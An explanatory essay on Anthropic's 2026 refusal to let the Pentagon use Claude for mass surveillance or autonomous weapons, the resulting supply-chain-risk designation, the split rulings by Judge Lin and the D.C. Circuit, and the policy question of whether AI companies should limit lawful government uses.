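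In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on another Pentagon platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include similar wording. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

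Amodei explained the refusals in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. He thought Claude wasn't reliable enough to fight without human control, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI allows things that existing law "was not written to address". Better models could remove the objection about reliability, and the Pentagon could test whether they had, but the objection about surveillance would remain until the law changed. Amodei also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

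On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. That law, passed in 1950, lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

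Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon what it wanted. The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and said they were "very close here".

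### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, and published extracts soon afterwards. Under the published terms, the Pentagon can use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but the models won't independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI kept its own safety filters and later added a sentence against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the safety arrangements as "safety theater".

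xAI reportedly accepted the all-lawful-uses standard for classified work in February. Google's agreement, as The Information reported in April, allows any lawful government purpose. It says that Google's AI shouldn't be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. The full contracts aren't public, so outsiders can't check how these clauses fit together.

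OpenAI and Google thus nominally have limits on the same two subjects as Anthropic, but a clause against autonomous weapons "where policy requires human control" allows any autonomous weapon that the policy allows. Current policy doesn't require a person to approve each attack. A defence secretary can also rewrite the policy, which would not have changed Anthropic's limit.

### A contract worth $100 million a year

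The Pentagon's fallback was to buy from these competitors. Michael said the move away from Anthropic was about two-thirds complete by June, MeriTalk reports. He said OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini were going onto classified networks and there was little disruption. Michael had an interest in saying this, but Palantir also said in October that the Pentagon had replaced Claude, so the switch seems to have happened, though slowly. The exception was hacking. No competitor had a model equal to Claude Mythos for this in the spring, and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Mythos within weeks of the ban.

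Without the designation, Anthropic could easily have afforded to walk away from the agreement, which was worth at most $100 million a year. Anthropic told the court that the designation and the bans that came with it could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even if that means only $2 billion, the punishment would cost 20 times as much as the lost contract. Anthropic was suing over these losses and so had a reason to estimate them generously, but some of the damage had already begun. More than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with worries, and one partner had switched to a competitor's model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

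Suppose Anthropic would give up $500 million a year to keep its two limits. It would then turn down a $100 million contract but give in to a threat of $2 billion. Now suppose it thinks there is an 80% chance that a court will block the punishment before it does much harm. The expected cost of refusing is then

0.8 × $100 million + 0.2 × $2 billion = $480 million

which is just low enough for Anthropic to refuse. In this example, the prospect of a quick court order gives the company bargaining power before it has even sued. Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic filed its case.

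A supplier that turns down a contract normally keeps control of its product, but the government might also have used the Defense Production Act to take Claude on its own terms. Lin pointed out that the threat to use the Act treated Anthropic as essential to national security, days before Hegseth declared the company a danger. The two threats are consistent as bargaining tactics, because both gave Anthropic more to lose by refusing. But the supply-chain laws require an actual security risk, and the offer to keep using Claude makes it harder to believe that Hegseth saw one.

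Refusing may also have improved Anthropic's public standing. The government's lawyers cited April and June reports of the company's growing revenue as evidence that the label hadn't hurt its reputation. Lin gave this evidence little weight because her injunction was already protecting the company by then.

Anthropic's position would have been much stronger if its competitors had refused the same two uses. The Pentagon would then have had to accept the limits, use a weaker model or build its own. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but they signed as individuals, and their employers kept supplying the Pentagon.

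### "An adversary" or "any person"

Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts. Lin struck down the first on 27 August. On 25 September a panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the second 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026).

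| Question | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Which law? | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk? | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Must the supplier act covertly or with bad intent? | yes | no |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | mainly to punish public criticism | because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Should Anthropic have had a say beforehand? | yes | no, the matter was urgent |
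| Result | designation struck down | designation upheld |

Part of the disagreement is over the wording of the laws. Section 3252 covers the risk that an adversary may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Lin read this as a rule against covert attacks that doesn't apply to a supplier who openly insists on contract terms. She also found that Hegseth hadn't met a requirement to consider less drastic measures, such as ending the contract, and explain to Congress why they wouldn't work. He had only stated that none were available.

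Section 4713 has a similar list of verbs but ends with "otherwise manipulate". National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted Anthropic's training of Claude as manipulation, because it builds in restrictions that stop the model from doing certain tasks. Bad intent wasn't necessary. In a passage quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority says the test is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". (CCIA, a technology trade association, filed a brief on Anthropic's side.)

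Henderson thought Congress had written the law against "nefarious actors" who use deception. She warned that, on the majority's reading, any contractor able and willing to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon finds unreasonable becomes a supply-chain risk. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, asks whether a cloud provider would also become one by threatening to shut off its service if the government doesn't pay. The majority's reading would at least let the government argue this, which is a good reason to prefer Henderson's.

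### What could Anthropic do to Claude?

The Pentagon originally justified the designation with a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The government later abandoned this claim. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, nobody disputed that Anthropic can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the model doesn't change by itself. To change it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon tests before deciding whether to use it.

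The remaining concern was about future models. The majority thought the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic would design Claude to withhold functions the Pentagon considered necessary and permitted by the contract (Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026)). The court also noted that Claude's restrictions had more than once blocked tasks government users wanted done. But in the example the government kept citing to Lin, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the commercial model, which has more safeguards than the government version. Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem.

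The fear has some basis. Testing can miss behaviour that appears only in rare situations, and NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that government lawyers told Lin AI models are too "enormous and opaque" to check like hardware. At the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May, Rao similarly called the technology "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). But this applies to OpenAI's and Google's models too. Lin observed that the government's only reason for singling out Anthropic was that it no longer trusted the company.

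### Punishment for speaking, or for refusing

Both courts agreed that the Constitution protected Anthropic's public statements, but they disagreed about whether those statements had caused the designation. The different wording of the two laws can't explain that disagreement.

Lin found strong evidence that they had. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk increased when Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance". In the government's records, nobody had called Anthropic a supply-chain risk until the argument became public, although the company had kept the same two limits for about two years.

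The D.C. Circuit saw "no causal connection", as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer quote it, and attributed the designation to the failed contract talks. The sequence of events gives this some support. On 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic if it didn't accept his terms, not if it kept talking to journalists. But newspapers had been covering the dispute since January, and it is hard to see how there could be *no* connection when the memo lists Anthropic's behaviour in the press as a reason. The refusal and the criticism probably both contributed. In that case the legal question is whether Hegseth would have done the same to a company that refused quietly. The government says he would have, but Lin decided it hadn't proved this.

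The courts also differed on how much to defer to the Pentagon during a war. Lin thought Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond, since it could have corrected the mistake about disabling Claude. The D.C. Circuit excused the Pentagon's haste because the war with Iran began within days of the dispute. When it refused to suspend the designation in April, it had weighed the military's needs against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Anthropic will nearly always lose that comparison, which leaves out the effect on other companies. They may accept terms they consider dangerous after seeing what happened to Anthropic. Trade associations of government contractors told Lin that their members feared similar treatment.

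### One valid designation is enough

The Pentagon needs only one valid designation to keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, and the D.C. Circuit's decision gives it one. The decision doesn't restore Trump's order to other agencies, such as the Treasury, or Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic, which the government's lawyers conceded had no legal basis.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government urged the court on 18 November to refuse, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad importance, as Foretek (2026) reported for Law360. On 20 November, before the court had announced a decision, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing, because it has overturned rulings in favour of the executive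 in three major cases since 2018. Those three cases are weak evidence of the odds without a count of the requests that failed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer say such petitions are generally unlikely to succeed, but they think this one has a better chance than most because of the dissent and the conflict with Lin's ruling.

Even a complete victory would not get Anthropic its contract back. Lin said the Pentagon is free to choose its supplier, and her order doesn't require it to use Claude. Her reasoning would protect a supplier that refuses some uses of its technology from being blacklisted for criticising the government, but she didn't decide whether a company's limits on use are protected speech.

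### Should a general have to ask?

The government's best argument is that voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic, whose views they may not share. Another company might refuse to let its software help defend an ally it disliked. Company limits could also cause delays. Michael says that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted a say in operations beyond its terms of use, and Amodei has said that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. Still, an officer responding to a missile attack should not have to wait for a company's permission.

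But if three competitors offer similar models, the government can still do whatever the law allows a few months after Anthropic refuses to sell. Anthropic's refusal comes closest to a veto when its model is much better than anyone else's, as Mythos was in the spring. A supplier's limits are therefore easiest to justify when they are least effective. If only one company had a model good enough to run an army, its refusal could stop an abuse, but its consent would also matter so much that nobody should be comfortable leaving the decision to its chief executive.

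The case for letting companies refuse is that "lawful" can cover a lot when the law is out of date. Congress hasn't decided whether agencies may buy location data from brokers, for example. The government's own lawyers decide first what counts as lawful, often in secret, and a court may not review a programme for years. If software replaces the analysts who might have objected, the company that makes it may be one of the few parties outside the government still able to refuse.

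But a company is a poor replacement for those analysts. An analyst sees what she is working on, whereas Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude. Companies also change their minds, as Google did about AI weapons. And a firm that depends on the government for chips, contracts or permission to release its models may compromise on surveillance rather than lose any of them.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, backed Anthropic in court but objects to how limits on surveillance are being set. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, EFF's Matthew Guariglia writes that a few powerful people at the military and an AI company shouldn't decide in "closed-door contract negotiations" how far the state can watch Americans. He blames Congress for leaving the public dependent on the "whims of private companies".

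A law against mass surveillance would address both sides' concerns fairly well. It would bind the Pentagon whichever model it bought, and elected representatives would have written it. Anthropic would also have much less reason to set its own limit, since a contract for "all lawful uses" would no longer cover mass surveillance. But Congress has been slow, and even the narrower bill on buying data from brokers never got a vote in the Senate.
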